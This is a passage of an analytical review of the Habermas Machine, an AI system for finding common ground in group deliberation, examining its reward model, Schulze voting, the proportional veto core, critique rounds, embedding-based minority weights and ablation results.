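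Participants in the training sessions ranked the statements soon after writing their opinions, in a round that lasted about 15 minutes. The reward model therefore learned to predict how people who have just written an opinion will react when they first read a statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes this as modeling people's "liking" of the statements, which seems right.

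The system predicts the votes participants would cast now, which is a suitable target if its purpose is to aggregate the views they hold now.

The claim that the system improves reflection needs support beyond accurate predictions, because a participant's rankings can rest on a mistake. Suppose a participant opposes compulsory voting because she thinks people who don't vote would go to prison. A good reward model will correctly predict that she ranks any draft in favor of compulsion near the bottom. She might rank those drafts differently if she learned that the penalty was a small fine. More training data of the same kind would only make the model better at predicting the ranking based on her mistake.

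The predictions also affect which statements a participant reads. A draft that directly challenged the reason behind her view might annoy her today but change her mind by next week. If the others in the group feel similarly, the simulated election will tend to discard that draft in favor of one they all like immediately.

The rankings capture a little thinking. Participants rank statements after reading them, so if an argument persuades people on the spot, the model can learn to score similar drafts higher. Rankings in the critique round come after participants have spent a few more minutes on the question. But a ranking doesn't record why someone preferred a statement, so a friendly tone can raise a statement's score as much as a good argument can.

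### What data a model of considered views would need

Decision theorists have tried to define a better target. Cailloux and Meinard (2018), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, argue that advice to a person who asks for help with a decision should rest on that person's deliberated judgment, which requires carefully examining arguments and counterarguments. They also explain how researchers could check a model of such judgments against evidence.

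For the Habermas Machine, this would mean asking people to rank the same statements twice. The first ranking would come straight after they write an opinion, as it does now. The second would come after they had read a balanced briefing, responded to the best objections to their view and perhaps waited a few days. The reward model would learn to predict the second ranking from the original opinion.

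A comparison group would have to rank the statements again after the same delay but without the briefing or the objections, because some rankings would change anyway.

A single paragraph of opinion may also be too little to predict from. Two people who both oppose lowering the voting age to 16 could read the same briefing and reach different views because one was worried about maturity and the other about turnout. The model would need information about what each person's view depends on. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a possible way to collect it. A language model leads each user through a dialogue in which they criticize an AI agent's behavior and work out their preferences, and the dialogue becomes the basis for a reward model of that user.

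Simulating participants' thinking with AI agents would be much cheaper, but the results could be badly wrong. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, studied 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason task, a well-known logic puzzle. Shao gave each person's pre-discussion answer to an AI agent and had the agents discuss the puzzle instead. After allowing for differences in how people and agents took part, the agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by about 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. The agents' consensus wasn't a good guide to whether the group had the right answer.

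Unlike logic puzzles, most political questions have no correct solution, so the error might be much larger or smaller for them. But it would be especially harmful in a system for finding common ground, because the system would report agreement that the real group would not have reached.

Real training data would avoid that problem but raise a political one, because someone has to write the briefing, and a different briefing could lead to different considered views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn of the fine line between improving a deliberation and "cooking the books". The risk is greater if the system casts predicted votes for people who never saw the briefing. It could then count a participant as supporting a statement she dislikes, on the assumption that she would have liked it if she had thought harder.

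Even if those predictions were perfect, the participants wouldn't have done any more thinking. A model of considered views might therefore be more useful for deciding what to show people than for voting on their behalf. If the model predicted that the participant who fears prison sentences would change her ranking after learning about the fine, the system could tell her about the fine and let her vote again.

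## How rankings are combined into one winning statement

Each simulated election combines five predicted rankings of 16 drafts to pick one winner. The system runs four of these elections, each with a new set of drafts, and participants then rank the four winners in the real election. Both kinds of election use the Schulze method.

All four simulated elections use the same five opinions and the same reward model, so a participant who loses the first will probably lose the other three, and the four statements on the screen may all lean toward the same position.

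### The Schulze method step by step

Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997, and Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, counts more than 200 organizations that use it. They include the software project Debian and the Spanish town of Silla, which uses it for referendums. It works like this:

1. For every pair of candidates, count how many voters prefer each one. With 16 drafts there are 120 pairs.
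2. Draw an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. The arrow's strength is the number of voters on the winning side.
3. Find the paths, or chains of arrows, that lead from one candidate to another. A path is only as strong as its weakest arrow.
4. For each pair, compare the strongest path in one direction with the strongest path back. The candidate with the stronger path ranks above the other.
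5. The winner is the candidate that no other candidate ranks above.

Schulze allows several measures of an arrow's strength, such as the margin of victory or the ratio of votes. They all give the same result when every voter ranks every candidate without ties.

If one draft beats each of the others head to head, no arrow leads to it and it wins immediately. The paths matter when no draft does this. Suppose seven people rank three drafts. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so the preferences form a cycle.

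| Pair | Strongest path forward | Strongest path back |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B, strength 5 | B→C→A, strength 4 |
| A and C | A→B→C, strength 5 | C→A, strength 4 |
| B and C | B→C, strength 5 | C→A→B, strength 4 |

A wins because it has the stronger path against both rivals, even though four of the seven voters prefer C to A. Every candidate in a cycle like this loses to another, and the method disregards the narrowest of the three defeats. An older rule, the Simpson-Kramer method, picks the candidate whose worst defeat is the weakest and would also choose A. Schulze describes the newer method as a slight modification of the older one and cites simulations in which the two agreed almost 99% of the time.

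Small groups can produce ties. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (Arora, Eppstein and Huynh) explains that the method is sure to find a single winner when all the margins of victory are different, but may otherwise need a tie-breaking procedure. In a group of five, the margins can't all be different, because the 120 pairs of drafts have only three possible results: 5 to 0, 4 to 1 and 3 to 2. If the three leading drafts beat one another in a circle, each by 3 to 2, their paths are equally strong and the choice among them is arbitrary.

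### Near-identical drafts

Sixteen drafts from one prompt will often include several that express nearly the same position. Under many voting rules, the presence of these near-duplicates alone can change which draft wins.

The Borda count, for example, gives a draft points for its position on each ballot. Suppose three members of a group prefer draft A to draft B and two prefer B to A. With two drafts, a first place earns one point, so A wins by 3 to 2. Now suppose the model adds a slightly reworded copy of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A first place now earns two points and a second place one. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and the copy gets 2, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Under plurality voting, which counts only first places, copies can instead hurt a popular draft by splitting its supporters.

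Under the Schulze method, A still beats both B and the copy by 3 to 2, and wins. Voting theorists call candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to one another. The Schulze method has a property called independence of clones, which means that adding a clone neither helps nor hurts the position it shares with the others. The economist Nicolaus Tideman complained in 1987 that the Simpson-Kramer method lacks this property, so a faction could gain by nominating many similar candidates.

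Tessler and colleagues say they chose the rule because it is independent of clones. This property seems even more useful here than in an ordinary election, since the number of clones depends on chance and on what the model tends to write. With the Borda count, a model could give pilot schemes an advantage just by drafting statements about them often.

However, two drafts count as clones only if no participant's ballot ranks a third draft between them. Even drafts that differ only in a clause about cost can fail this test, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Small errors in the reward model's scores could easily cause this. Chooi and colleagues call the property brittle for this reason, and cite an election in which near-clones affect the Schulze result.

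### Adding up scores instead

The 2022 forerunner didn't hold a vote. Bakker and colleagues combined the predicted agreement scores directly with a social welfare function, a formula that economists use to turn individual well-being into a single figure for a group. They used a whole family of these functions:

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of the n members, and α sets how much the formula penalizes inequality between them. When α is 0, W is the average score, which is the utilitarian version. When α is 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so W is instead defined as the nth root of the product of the scores. As α goes to infinity, W approaches the lowest score in the group. Bakker and colleagues call this limit Rawlsian, because Rawls argued for arrangements that are best for the worst-off member.

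Suppose four of a group's five members would rate one statement 6 ("agree") and the fifth would rate it 2 ("disagree"), while all five would rate another statement 5 ("somewhat agree").

| α | Scores 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 | Scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5.2 | 5 |
| 1 (product) | 4.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Infinity (lowest score) | 2 | 5 |

The first statement has the better average, but the statement that everyone finds acceptable wins once α reaches a little under 0.6, which represents a fairly mild dislike of inequality.

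The choice of method made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues had the system choose statements to maximize the average, the product or the lowest of the scores, and then asked participants to rate them. No method did best on the measure it was meant to maximize. Only one comparison was clearly different from chance, and it was the opposite of what the methods were designed to produce. The lowest rating was higher for statements chosen to maximize the average score than for statements chosen to maximize the lowest score.

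Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already helps the least satisfied member, so the three methods give similar results. Prediction error is probably another cause. The lowest of five predicted scores may be the lowest only because the model got it wrong, whereas errors partly cancel out in an average. The drafts may also have been too alike for the choice of formula to matter.

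The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether groups care how a system balances their members' interests, because the participants never got statements that clearly differed in this respect. It suggests that a better rule for combining rankings may achieve little until the drafts are more varied and the predictions more accurate.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues give a different reason for the later move to rankings. They consider it questionable to assume, as welfare functions do and as Bakker and colleagues did for simplicity, that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed against another's. Weighing strengths also rewards exaggeration, because someone who mildly dislikes a statement can pull the average down further by pretending to hate it.

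A ranked ballot limits this, since a participant can't put a statement lower than last. But it also discards how strongly each member prefers one statement to another, which a group might want to take into account. In the example above, four members would rank the first statement higher and one would rank the second higher, so the Schulze method would pick the first by 4 to 1. It would do the same if the fifth member had only a slight preference, because their ballot would be the same.

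### The objection that the method favors majorities

Chooi and colleagues think the Schulze method is the wrong way to find common ground because it lets even a slim majority override everyone else. If three of five members rank a draft first, it wins, however much the other two dislike it. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues reply that this was true on average and doesn't guarantee that a minority will have influence in any particular group.

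They prefer the proportional veto core, which they also use to assess whether 16 drafts are enough. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced it in 1981 for a fixed list of statements. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block. In this version, which needs no allowance ε, a coalition can block a statement if the coalition's share of the group plus the share of the list that all its members prefer to that statement exceeds 100%.

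Suppose there are three equally likely statements and five people. Three people rank the statements A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so the Schulze method picks A. The core gives a different answer:

- The two people in the minority are 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the list to it. They prefer B and C to A, which is 67% of the list, so they can block A.
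- The three people in the majority need to prefer more than 40% of the list to B. They prefer only A, which is 33%, so they can't block it. The other two have no reason to block B, since it is their favorite.
- All five people prefer B to C, so together they can block C.

Only B is in the core. Two people rank it first and the other three rank it second, while two of the five rank A last.

The majority could reasonably complain about this result. Three of the five people prefer A to B, and many people would think that should settle a decision about what to do. But a group statement is supposed to represent everyone. For that purpose, a statement that nobody ranks last seems better than one that 40% of the group ranks last, so this is a strong objection to using the Schulze method here.

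### A rule based on vetoes

One of Moulin's procedures always finds a statement in the core. Voters take turns striking out the remaining statement they like least, until only one is left. In a group of five with 16 drafts, each member strikes out exactly three, leaving one. The Habermas Machine could run the procedure on its predicted ballots without asking participants to do anything more. Chooi and colleagues also suggest keeping another voting rule but restricting it to statements in the core.

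Changing the simulated election would matter more than changing the real one. In a group of five, one member can block a statement only if they prefer more than 80% of the list to it. In the simulated election, which has 16 drafts, one member can therefore block the three they like least. The real election has only four statements, so one member can't block any of them, because even the statement they rank last has only 75% of the list above it.

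Chooi and colleagues also argue that the Schulze method's independence of clones can be a weakness. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements, which everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under the Schulze method, because the 99 neutral statements count as a single rival. Under the core, the minority can block the insult because they prefer the other 99% of the list.

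The Schulze method and the core differ in whether the number of times a model writes a statement should affect the result. The Schulze method treats the 99 copies of the neutral statement as an accident that shouldn't influence the vote, while the core treats their number as a sign of how far the insult is from the mainstream. But if the model wrote 99 insults and one neutral statement, the minority would have almost no power to block the insults. A group that uses the core therefore has to trust what the model tends to write more than a group that uses the Schulze method does.

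### How often the difference matters

To compare voting rules, Chooi and colleagues simulated voters with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each of six American political topics, the model played 100 people with different backgrounds and politics. It wrote one statement for each person and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The researchers then used each voting rule to choose a winner from 20 of the statements, based on the preferences of 20 of the voters.

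The researchers scored the winners by their critical ε, the smallest allowance that would put a statement in the core for all 100 voters and statements. A score of zero means that no coalition can block the statement. In the five-person example, A's score is about 0.07, because the minority prefers 67% of the list to A and needs only 60% to block A.

They also had a GPT model write common-ground statements directly, and repeated this part of the test with voters who were all conservatives. These are the average scores on abortion, the most divisive topic:

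| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | – |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | – |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | – |
| Plurality voting | 0.0865 | – |
| Statement picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |
| GPT, topic only | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, with the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| GPT, with the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
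| GPT, with descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |

The Schulze method's score was much worse than the veto method's, but still low. An average of 0.0108 means that the best-placed coalition had, on average, about one percentage point more than it needed to block the winner. On the other five topics, the Schulze averages were between 0.003 and 0.004. Cases like the one with five people are possible, but serious violations were uncommon in these simulations. Chooi and colleagues could fairly answer that a minority wants a guarantee, and that a good average doesn't help the group that gets the bad result.

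The Borda count came second on every topic, although nobody designed it to satisfy the core. It is also easy to explain to participants. But in the earlier example, a single reworded draft could overturn its result, so it would be a risky choice for a system that produces many similar drafts.

In Chooi and colleagues' averages, even the GPT version that was given the rankings beat the Schulze method on only two of the six topics, abortion and policing. These averages only partly support their claim that GPT's statements did better than many standard rules, including the Schulze method.

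With conservative voters, three of GPT's four versions scored worse on abortion than a statement picked at random, while the veto method's score hardly changed. That is a good reason to hold some kind of vote after drafting the statements.

The evidence is limited because no real people wrote or ranked any of these statements. GPT-5-mini was an imperfect substitute. When the researchers asked models to rank all 100 statements at once, the models often produced much the same ranking for very different people, so the researchers had to ask for the ten best and ten worst, then repeat this with the rest. The veto method's success is also unsurprising, since it is designed to find statements in the core. Still, the standard voting rules showed the same pattern on data from real elections, with the Borda count best and plurality voting worst.

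### Several statements instead of one

Generative social choice avoids some of this conflict by producing a slate of statements. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the procedure. If 100 residents are to get five statements, each should represent 20 people.

The residents first write their opinions. A language model then looks for the statement that would most please the 20th most satisfied resident, so at least 20 people should like it. The system assigns this statement to the 20 residents it predicts would rate it highest and sets them aside. It repeats the process with the remaining 80 and continues until it has five statements.

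The resulting slate satisfies a version of justified representation, which means that no 20 residents would all rate the same missing statement above the one each of them got. A minority of 20 with a shared view is therefore guaranteed a statement it can accept, whatever the other 80 think.

This guarantee depends on the language model finding the best statement for the required number of people. In practice, changing that number didn't affect the model's output enough, so the researchers had to generate several options from clusters and random samples of opinions. Revel and Pénigaud note that participants liked statements from a simple prompt about as much as those from the full procedure. The guarantee may still be worth having, because average ratings can be high even when one group is left unrepresented.

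Chooi and colleagues point out that this method protects minorities without finding common ground, since no statement has to appeal to people on different sides. If the residents wanted only one statement, it would have to represent all 100, and the model would be used to find the statement that most pleases the least satisfied person. This is also the goal of the Rawlsian welfare function, which Bakker and colleagues tried without success.

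### Participants who misreport their views

Every method so far assumes that people are honest about what they want. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that dishonest opinions could lead to a group statement that doesn't reflect the real common ground, and that the system's complexity makes the effects hard to predict. Participants might learn to manipulate the system after using it several times, even if they don't understand how it works.

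The designers chose the Schulze method partly because it resists strategic voting, but voters can still sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the election with seven voters, A wins, which is the worst result for the two people who rank the drafts B, C, A. If they pretend to prefer C to B, C beats B by 4 to 3. C already beats A by 4 to 3, so it now wins, and the two get their second choice instead of their last. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any ranked voting rule in which three or more candidates can win is open to this kind of strategy, unless the rule leaves the result to chance or to a single voter. Voters can also be strategic under a veto rule, by saving their strike when someone else is about to remove a draft they dislike.

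The two voters could plan this only if they knew roughly how the other five would rank the statements, and in a Habermas Machine session they would mostly be guessing.

Participants have a better opportunity to gain influence by exaggerating when they write their opinions. Someone with mild doubts about compulsory voting could describe it as an outrage against liberty. In the simulated election, this can change the order of that person's predicted ballot but can't make the ballot count twice. But the generative model also receives the opinion, and no rule limits how much one forceful paragraph affects the drafts. If all 16 drafts make concessions to the supposed outrage, the winning statement will include a concession whichever draft is chosen.

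Nobody knows how common this would be. Participants in the 2023 experiments had little reason to lie, because the statements had no consequences. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call for tests in which people try to manipulate the system, and for research on detecting insincere opinions or encouraging honest ones. They add that strategic voting can sometimes help groups form coalitions and reach consensus. The two voters who switch to C are arguably compromising, although the other voters don't know it.

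### Why a vote can't show that people reflected

A voting rule uses only the rankings to pick a winner, not the reasons behind them. If one group studies the voting age for a month and another only glances at the statements before ranking them, the same rankings produce the same winner. A better rule can therefore only represent the rankings more fairly. This supports the claim that the Habermas Machine aggregates opinions well, but it is not evidence that the machine improves reflection.

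Revel and Pénigaud similarly distinguish two standards for systems that represent collective opinion. Under the mirror criterion, people should be able to recognize themselves in the result. Under the reflective criterion, they should have examined their own aims in light of conflicting values. Independence of clones, the proportional veto core and justified representation help only with the mirror criterion.

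In the real election, participants read four statements and decide which they prefer, and some may notice an argument they hadn't considered. They would do the same reading and comparing if the system counted their votes by another rule or didn't count them at all.

The choice of rule could indirectly affect reflection, because it determines which statement participants criticize next. In the example with five people, the Schulze method would select statement A, which two of them like least, and the veto rule would select B. Those two might think harder about A because they object to it, or they might dismiss it and engage more seriously with B. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to the two rules and then comparing how well participants can explain the case against their own position.

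## How participants' critiques change the statement

Participants privately critique the statement that won the first vote. The generative model then receives their critiques along with the question, their opinions and the winning statement, but not the three statements that lost. Drafting and selection run again, and participants vote on four revised statements, then choose between the winning revision and the original winner.

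A critique can affect the result in two ways, because both the generative model and the reward model receive it in their prompts. Suppose the first winning statement opposes lowering the voting age, and a participant writes that it leaves out 16-year-olds who pay tax. The generative model may now write drafts that mention these taxpayers. The reward model can also predict that this participant will prefer such drafts, which it might not have predicted from an opinion that never mentioned tax.

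The 2023 experiments stopped after one round of critiques, although Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that the process could continue. A second round would make sessions longer, but it would let critics check whether the revision addressed their objections and let other participants object to the changes made in response.

Nobody replies to a critique directly. If someone writes that fines for not voting would hurt the poor most, the other participants learn of the objection only if a revised statement mentions it. The critic can see whether the statement changed but gets no explanation if it didn't.

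### The preference for revised statements

The main experiments had three cohorts, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups. In their final choice, participants preferred the revised winner to the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time, with margins of error of no more than three percentage points. The preference remained after Tessler and colleagues allowed for statement length, which also affected how people ranked and rated the statements. The representative UK sample preferred the revisions too.

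In a typical group of five, then, about three members preferred the revision and one or two preferred the original. The percentages combine all participants, so they don't show whether those who preferred the original were mostly in the majority or the minority. If a revision appeals to two dissenters because it gives up something a majority member cared about, the group's overall preference can rise even though that member likes the statement less.

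Another possible explanation for the preference is effort justification, the tendency to value things more after working for them. The revised statement always came second, after participants had put some work into it. Tessler and colleagues cite a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, in which students who had to go through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked the group more than students who got in easily. Participants might likewise have preferred any second statement, even if the system had ignored their critiques.

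### Statements drafted without the critiques

To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 245 participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, then rated and ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the critiques and one that hadn't.

Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The estimate is 0.34, with a standard error of 0.12. If this is on the log-odds scale, like the estimates in the researchers' comparison with human mediators, participants would pick a statement that used their critiques over one that didn't about 58% of the time.

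Effort justification and order can't explain this result, because participants had done the same work and written their critiques before they read either kind of statement. The critiques must have helped the system write or select statements that people liked better. Still, 58% is lower than the roughly two thirds in the main cohorts. The two figures come from different comparisons, but effort or timing may account for part of the higher one.

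The experiment doesn't show why the critiques helped. The machine may simply have had more information about each participant, since the opinions are short and a critique adds a second paragraph. If participants had written more about their own opinion, without seeing any statement, the next drafts might have improved just as much. An experiment could easily compare critiques with longer opinions.

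In Blair and Larson's prompted Habermas Machine, a language model wrote each person's critique from that person's opinion, so the critiques added no new information about anyone. The resulting statements scored worse than the best of four ordinary drafts, as one would expect if critiques help mainly by giving the system new information. But this is very weak evidence, not least because the researchers had picked the best draft using the same score they used for the comparison.

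Participants may also have liked the revisions because they recognized their own points in them. This is acceptable in a text meant to represent them, but it doesn't mean they found the text better argued.

The comparison may not have fully isolated the effect of the critiques. In a figure caption, Tessler and colleagues call the statement written without critiques an "initial statement", which suggests that the model drafted it from the opinions alone. If so, only the revised statements could build on a text that had already won a vote, which may explain some of their advantage. A stricter control would give both versions of the machine the winning initial statement and withhold only the critiques from one of them.

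### Measuring whose views a statement carries

A group may prefer a revised statement because it moves toward the people who objected. To test this, Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to measure how far each statement leaned toward either side. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Their encoder, Sentence-T5, produces 768 numbers for each text.

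The researchers first embedded two short sentences for every question. For a question on taxes, one was "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes." and the other was its negation. They then drew a line between the two points and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. If **a** is the embedding of the sentence that agrees, **d** the one that disagrees and **x** the text in question, the position can be written as

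s(x) = (**x** − **d**) · (**a** − **d**) / |**a** − **d**|²

The sentence that disagrees scores 0 and the one that agrees scores 1. The score measures only a text's position along the line between them, so it leaves out other features, such as the text's tone or most of its reasons.

People who rated the position statement higher tended to write opinions that scored closer to "agree". The correlation was 0.64, so the scores account for about 41% of the variation in the ratings. In 96% of cases, the group statement scored between the most extreme opinions in the group.

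The last step was a regression, which estimates how much each member's opinion contributes to the group statement. It treats the statement's score as a weighted average of the members' scores:

s(statement) ≈ w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Many sets of weights would give the same average for a single group, so the researchers estimated the weights across many groups with the same split, such as four against one. For each split, they added up the weights of the members whose initial ratings put them in the minority, and then averaged these totals across the splits.

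Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a combined weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The second figure's standard error of 0.03 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.42, so the minority's extra weight is probably real but could be very small.

Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on the scale and the minority's average 0.2. With a minority weight of 0.29 before the critiques, the statement scores about 0.63. With a weight of 0.36 afterward, it scores about 0.58. The critiques have moved the statement toward the minority by 7% of the distance between the two averages, but it is still closer to the majority.

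Tessler and colleagues think the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority then criticizes it, and the revision moves toward the critics. This is plausible, since people who already like a statement have fewer changes to ask for. The session on compulsory voting fits this explanation, because the revision changed little after the lone dissenter had dropped out. But one session is weak evidence, and a direct test would compare the majority's and minority's critiques with the changes the system made.

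A revision could also move toward the minority's view without being better common ground. Tessler and colleagues reply that groups preferred the statements that used their critiques, and probably wouldn't have if the system had just traded one side's support for the other's.

A weight of 0.36 gives the minority slightly more than its share if the statement is meant to report where the group stands. But if everyone should be able to endorse the statement, the minority might reasonably get even more weight. Either way, the extra weight gives participants another reason to exaggerate their critiques.

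### What the weights can miss

A statement can score in the middle of the line because it offers a real compromise, lists the arguments on both sides, or is too vague to take a position. It might also propose something new, like the non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which the regression still represents as a certain share of each side's view. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the measure imperfect for this reason.

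The check against participants' ratings used opinions, which usually take a side, so it doesn't resolve this problem. A group statement more often acknowledges both sides, and no single person's rating can show whether the statement's score is right.

Embeddings can also reflect a text's wording rather than the opinion it supports. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this by using a language model to rewrite people's statements in two ways. One version kept the opinion but changed the wording, and the other kept most of the wording but reversed the opinion. An encoder that captured people's views would place the original closer to the version with the same opinion.

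Across 875 of these sets, Sentence-T5-XL, from the same family as the encoder used for the Habermas Machine, got this right only 48.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In one set, the original view was that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The encoder rated this as more similar to a copy that said "illegal" and gave religion a place in politics (0.87) than to a rewording that kept the original view (0.82). Three other widely used encoders were right only 6.3% to 26.7% of the time.

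This doesn't show that the minority weights are wrong. Blair and colleagues compared whole embeddings, while the Habermas Machine's designers used only the direction that separates "agree" from "disagree". Using only that direction should remove much of the effect of wording, because the two sentences that define it are about the same topic and differ mainly in stance. Blair and colleagues also found that the embeddings contain information about stance. When they used participants' votes on each topic to learn which directions mattered, accuracy on the same difficult sets rose to 81.1%.

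But those results came from using 20 directions per topic. Accuracy on ordinary data rose as the number of directions increased from one to about 20, then leveled off, so a single direction probably misses part of what makes people accept or reject a text. Two people might both oppose compulsory voting, one because of the cost and the other because it limits liberty. They could have the same score on a single direction, and a revision that addressed only one person's objection might not move the statement along that direction at all.

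In the experiment with human mediators, outside raters judged whether statements included the minority's view and found no clear difference between the machine's statements and the human ones. That experiment had no critique round, so no one rated revised statements. Asking raters to compare initial and revised statements would show whether people notice a higher minority weight.

The weights are also averages, so a particular minority may have less influence than they suggest. If the minority's weight were 0.10 in half of the groups and 0.62 in the other half, the average would still be 0.36. The higher weight in the second half wouldn't help a dissenter in the first, and the voting rule doesn't protect that dissenter either.

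Other systems may weight opinions differently. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked participants whether they thought their view was in the minority. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. Participants could not critique a summary and have it revised, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the Habermas Machine's first statements were already proportional before anyone critiqued them. The studies also differ in group size, training and how they measured representation.

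### Does writing a critique help the critic think?

The critique round is the most promising part of a session for reflection. Participants can rate and rank statements on a first impression, but to write a critique they have to put into words their response to a text that contains other people's views. Someone who dislikes the statement has to work out why, and may find that the objection is weaker than it felt or applies to only one sentence.

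Participants can critique a statement without addressing the other side's reasons. An opponent of compulsory voting could write that the statement is too long, or just repeat that fines are wrong. Another might write that low turnout does leave some people unheard, but that fines would hurt the same people. The system accepts all three critiques, although only the last deals with a reason from the other side. Looking for faults in a statement could even make people more certain of their original view.

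Palomo Hernández accepts that the Habermas Machine might encourage people to reflect on their own preferences, but objects that this reflection doesn't rest on public argument, in which people justify their views to each other. Private reflection can still be valuable, but because participants don't reply to each other, nobody corrects a critique that rests on a factual mistake. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

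Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that in surveys after the sessions, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, and many said they had learned about the issue and about other viewpoints. These answers are encouraging, but they cover the whole session, not just the critiques. Critiques don't seem necessary for people's positions to converge, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won without a critique round.

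The experiment with 245 participants varied what the machine did with their critiques and measured how they ranked the statements. It shows that critiques improve the statement in the group's view, which supports the aggregation claim. It can't show whether writing a critique improves the critic's own judgment of the issue, because every participant wrote critiques.

A simple first step would be to read participants' existing critiques and count how many respond to an opposing reason. If very few do, the critique round is unlikely to cause much reflection in its present form. If many do, it would be worth testing whether writing critiques affects how much participants reflect.

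To isolate the effect of writing a critique, researchers could randomly assign different writing tasks within each group, since participants never talk to each other. Half would critique the first winning statement. The others would spend the same few minutes correcting its spelling and punctuation, so that they read it just as closely without having to respond to it. The system would ignore the critiques and corrections and draft the revisions from the opinions and the first winning statement. Everyone in the group would then read the same revised statements.

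A few days later, participants would explain the other side's best argument and say why it does or doesn't persuade them. People who hold the opposing view would judge whether each explanation was fair, without knowing which participants had written a critique. Changing position wouldn't by itself count as success.

With 245 participants, such an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, if each person counted once. A single paragraph may well have a smaller effect. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the same probability, researchers would need about 800 people, less than half the number who took part in the three main cohorts.

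## Which components earn the participants' endorsement

Researchers can test what a component contributes with an ablation, which means removing the component and seeing whether people like the statements less. Bakker and colleagues ran one on the Habermas Machine's forerunner in 2022, and Tessler and colleagues ran another on the Habermas Machine itself. Their results seem to differ on which component matters most.

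### Removing parts of the forerunner

Bakker and colleagues compared four versions of their system:

- The full version wrote 16 drafts with the fine-tuned model, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted average agreement.
- The second version used the same fine-tuned model but wrote only one draft, so there was nothing to select.
- The few-shot version was ordinary Chinchilla, with three earlier consensus statements in its prompt as examples.
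- The zero-shot version was ordinary Chinchilla without the examples.

Each version wrote two statements per question, and 530 participants in groups of five rated them all. Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 1.5 compared with few-shot prompting (0.40 on the log-odds scale). Selection multiplied the odds by about a further 1.1 (0.12 on the same scale). The three examples in the prompt made no clear difference.

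In a separate experiment with 224 people, the full version beat few-shot prompting 80% of the time and zero-shot prompting 82% of the time. A statement won when the group's average agreement with it was higher, so some members may have preferred the losing statement. Bakker and colleagues describe the full version's advantage over the version without selection as comparable to a win rate of only about 59%.

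On these figures, fine-tuning matters about three times as much as selection, but other results from the same paper make the order less certain. When 267 people discussed topics that the training data didn't cover, fine-tuning added 0.35 and selection 0.26, a difference well within the margin of error.

For questions that had divided a group at the start, the researchers also counted how often a statement split the group less than the original position statement had, and how often a version of the machine found a statement that everyone in the group supported.

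| Version | Less divisive than the position statement | Unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Few-shot prompting | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned, one draft | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 | 65.6% | 40.8% |

Fine-tuning alone did nothing for unanimity, while selection raised it by nine percentage points. (The formula ignores neutral ratings, so a "unanimous" group could include someone who was undecided.)

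An example in the paper's appendix suggests a reason. Four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and three of them opposed a ban. The statement from the version without selection proposed a ban in homes with children. One participant agreed, one disagreed and two were neutral. The full version's statement supported a ban in public places but not at home. Two participants strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed, and the one who wanted a ban somewhat disagreed.

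Both statements are short and clear, and they differ mainly in the position they take. Fine-tuning may therefore mostly improve the writing, while selection finds a position that more of the group likes. This division is only approximate, because participants' quality ratings also rose with both steps.

### Why the 2024 results look different

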